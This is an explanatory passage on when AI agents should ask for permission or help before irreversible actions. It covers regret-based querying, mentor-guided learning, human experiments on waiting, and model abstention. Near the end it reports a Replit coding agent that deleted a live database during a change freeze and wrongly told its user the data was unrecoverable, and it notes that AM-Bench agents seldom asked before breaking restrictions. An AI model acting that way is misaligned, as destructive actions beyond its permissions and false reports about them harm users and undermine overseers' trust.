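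In their example, the robot has to turn off a switch across a building and is unsure whether it may change a carpet, three boxes and some doors. To find which of these features are relevant, it first plans as if it could change them all. The best route crosses the carpet, so the carpet is relevant. It then plans again with the carpet off limits, finds a route that moves box 1 and opens door 2, and marks those as relevant too. It continues until no new features appear. Zhang and colleagues prove that this procedure finds every route that could be best under some set of permissions.

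Suppose the routes take these numbers of steps:

| Route | What it changes | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| Across the carpet | Carpet | 6 |
| Past box 1 | Box 1 and door 2 | 8 |
| Past box 2 | Box 2 and door 2 | 10 |
| Around the boxes | Door 2 | 15 |

Box 3 and door 3 aren't on any of these routes, so the robot needn't ask whether it could change them. The answer would have an EVPI of zero.

If the robot has learned that it may open door 2 but mustn't dirty the carpet, it can go around the boxes in 15 steps. It may still have time for one more question. Zhang and colleagues choose the question q with the smallest *maximum regret*:

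MR(q) = max over q′ and C of [u(q′, C) − u(q, C)]

C is the set of features the user wouldn't mind the robot changing, q′ is any other question it could have asked, and u(q, C) is the value of its best permitted route after it asks q. If the robot asks about box 1, the worst case is that only box 2 is movable, and it takes 15 steps instead of 10, a regret of 5. If it asks about box 2, the worst case is that only box 1 is movable, and it takes 15 steps instead of 8, a regret of 7. It should therefore ask about box 1, because that question has the smaller worst-case regret.

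This calculation requires no credences, which helps when the robot has no basis for them. If it has them, it can do better on average by using them. For example, if there is a 10% chance that box 1 is movable and a 90% chance that box 2 is, asking about box 1 saves 0.1 × 7 = 0.7 steps on average and asking about box 2 saves 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, so a robot that decides by the average should ask about box 2.

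The method guarantees that the robot never changes anything without permission, but only if the robot's map of the building is correct, its list of features is complete and the user answers accurately. Zhang and colleagues also assume that permission to change one feature reveals nothing about the others. Each additional relevant feature can double the amount of planning, although their algorithm rules out many combinations without planning a route for them, including 11 of the 16 in the example.

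The robot in Zhang, Durfee and Singh's 2018 paper knows at least one safe route before it chooses its question. Their 2020 paper, *Querying to Find a Safe Policy under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, drops that assumption. The robot tries to ask as few questions as possible, on average, before it either finds a safe plan or proves that none exists. If none exists, it can report this instead of choosing the least bad side effect.

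A program can also use regret to decide when to stop asking questions. In Regan and Boutilier's experiments, the program needed to calculate maximum regret only to check whether it had fallen to an acceptable level, and could have checked every few questions instead of after each one. Plans chosen to limit regret came much closer to the true optimum than plans chosen for the best worst case.

### Asking for help in unfamiliar situations

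Zhang and colleagues' robot knows what its actions will do and is unsure only whether the user will mind. An agent in a new environment may also be unsure what its actions will do. Suppose it has two untried actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. Without help, it can learn which is which only by trying one, and it can't undo a wrong choice.

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) give the agent a *mentor* who shows it what to do whenever it asks. In each round, the agent's score is its probability of avoiding an irreparable mistake, so its chance of surviving all T rounds is the product of the scores. Its regret is the mentor's chance of survival minus its own. Plaut and colleagues want both this regret and the proportion of rounds in which the agent asks for help to approach zero as T grows.

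This is provably impossible in general. If the agent asks in a shrinking proportion of rounds, then in the worst case its regret approaches 1, meaning that it almost certainly causes a catastrophe that the mentor would have avoided. The proof divides the possible situations into many small sections, where knowing the right action in one section doesn't help the agent choose in the next. The agent can't ask about most sections, so it has to guess in those. Each wrong guess adds a small risk, but the risks accumulate. With a 1% chance of disaster per mistake, an agent that makes 500 mistakes has less than a 1% chance of avoiding disaster.

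This result holds even if advice for one situation is nearly as good in a similar one, an assumption that Plaut and colleagues call *local generalization*:

|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L × ‖x − x′‖

Here μ(x, a) is the chance that action a avoids catastrophe in situation x, m(x) is what the mentor would do there, and ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between situations x and x′. L limits how quickly the advice can become dangerous as the situation changes.

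The problem becomes solvable if the mentor's way of choosing also belongs to a known class of rules that an agent could learn if mistakes were harmless. The agent predicts what the mentor would do, then finds the most similar earlier situation in which the mentor chose that action. If that situation is close enough to the current one, the agent acts on its prediction. Otherwise, it asks the mentor. It also occasionally asks at random to improve its predictions. Learning the mentor's rule limits how many mistakes the agent makes, and checking for similarity limits how dangerous each mistake can be.

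*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the guarantee to an agent that must also earn rewards and is never reset. The paper compares the agent's total reward with what the mentor would have earned from the same starting point, so if the agent ruins its prospects early, the reward it loses later also counts against it. Under much the same assumptions, the agent's average shortfall per step and the rate at which it asks for help both approach zero.

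The agent never observes its rewards and learns only from the mentor's actions, so it can match the mentor without knowing the mentor's objective. That suits an agent that is unsure what it should want, but the agent also inherits the mentor's mistakes. If the mentor would eventually cause a catastrophe, the guarantee doesn't prevent the agent from doing the same.

The rate of asking may also fall very slowly. If n numbers describe a situation, the limit on questions over T steps grows in proportion to T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). Ignoring constant factors, the limit over a million steps is about 3% of steps for n = 1 but 53% for n = 10, and real situations usually take far more than ten numbers to describe. Plaut and colleagues say that their algorithm isn't ready for practical use. It has to measure similarity perfectly, which amounts to detecting every unfamiliar situation, and nobody knows how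 to build a detector that good. They suggest that starting with a set of recorded examples could greatly reduce the number of questions.

Unfamiliarity also differs from importance. The agent will ask about a strange but harmless situation, and it won't ask about one close to disaster if its similarity measure treats that situation as familiar. Combining the distance check with an estimate of the answer's value could reduce the number of questions, but the agent would then need some idea of the stakes, which Plaut and colleagues' method doesn't require.

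In *When to Ask for Help*, Xie, Tajwar and colleagues (2022) take a more practical approach to robots that get stuck in training, for example by pushing an object off a table. Their algorithm learns to detect and avoid states that the robot can't get out of alone, and asks for help if the robot enters one. In simulated control tasks, it needed less training and fewer interventions than earlier methods. But a person can fix these mistakes, for example by picking up the object, while Plaut and colleagues are concerned with mistakes that nobody can repair.

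### Do people wait when they should?

Economists were testing the irreversibility effect in the laboratory by the 1990s, when Alexandra Rauchs and Marc Willinger ran experiments on sequential choices. In a later experiment, Oprea, Friedman and Anderson (2009), in *Learning to Wait*, gave people an investment opportunity whose value V rose and fell at random. They could pay a fixed cost C at any moment to take it, but couldn't undo the investment, and the opportunity might disappear while they waited. The best strategy is to invest when V first reaches

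V* = (1 + w*) × C

where w* is the premium for waiting, which depends on how V tends to change, how much it fluctuates and how likely the opportunity is to disappear. If C is 10 and w* is 0.5, for example, one should hold out until the investment is worth 15, although it would already be profitable at 11.

When the best premium was low, people on average invested close to the right moment. When it was medium or high, they invested too early, although they did wait longer in conditions that called for it. They improved with practice and were approaching the best strategy by the last 20 rounds. They responded too little to differences in how much the value fluctuated and how likely the opportunity was to disappear. They also reacted more consistently to losses from investing too soon than to opportunities missed by waiting.

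People can learn the value of waiting, but these participants learned it over many rounds, practice that someone deciding whether to build on a valley or have a child doesn't get. The participants also knew they wanted money and were unsure only what the investment would be worth. The experiment therefore provides little evidence on whether people notice when a decision is sensitive to uncertainty about what they want.

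### Do AI agents stop before irreversible steps?

Language models can learn to hold back when they are unsure of an answer. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) describes a training method that gives a model a fallback to use instead of guessing. At any given error rate, the trained model solved more problems than the baseline, and it often wrote that it was uncertain before choosing the fallback. Although it trained only on mathematics problems, it also learned to decline unanswerable questions about history, medicine and morality. On a measure that rewards declining the right questions and no others, it scored between 0.472 and 0.677, depending on a setting in the method, compared with 0.590 for an ordinary model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507.

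But a model can be certain how to delete a folder and still not know whether the user wants it deleted. The AM-Bench results described earlier are more relevant, because the agents in those tests seldom asked anything before breaking an unclear restriction.

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, reported that a coding agent from the company Replit had deleted a live database during a freeze on changes. The agent told him that he couldn't restore the data, but he later found that he could. A single incident doesn't show how often agents do this, but it shows that a rule about irreversible steps depends on how well the agent judges which steps are irreversible.

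OpenAI, in its *Model Spec* (2025), asks its models to limit unwanted side effects, especially ones that are hard to undo, and to check with the user before significant ones without interrupting more than necessary. Anthropic, in the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, asks for special caution before destructive actions, on the grounds that pausing for human confirmation is usually most worthwhile then. The value of information supports this advice, because a question can prevent an irreversible mistake only if it is asked beforehand.

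Some rules require more caution than an agent that averages over its possible objectives would choose. The rules used in *SIGMA* (2026) tell a model facing possibly irreversible consequences to "accept a worse expected outcome in exchange for a reduction in variance". The stated reason is that people can usually return to a missed opportunity but can't repair a catastrophe. When that is true and better information is coming, waiting often has the higher expected value anyway, as it does for the landowner when her credence in income is 0.6.

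The rule makes a difference when her credence is 0.8 and her buildings are permanent. An agent that averages should then build immediately, but one that follows the rule might wait, giving up 2 points on average to avoid a possible loss of 10. If the chance to build is about to expire, waiting is also irreversible, and the rule gives no clear answer.

A designer may still want the rule because the agent's credences could be wrong. In the landowner's case, waiting has the higher average whenever the evidence supports a credence in income below two thirds. If an agent deciding for her has a credence of 80%, but its designers think the evidence supports only 60%, they should want it to wait, even if they care only about the average.
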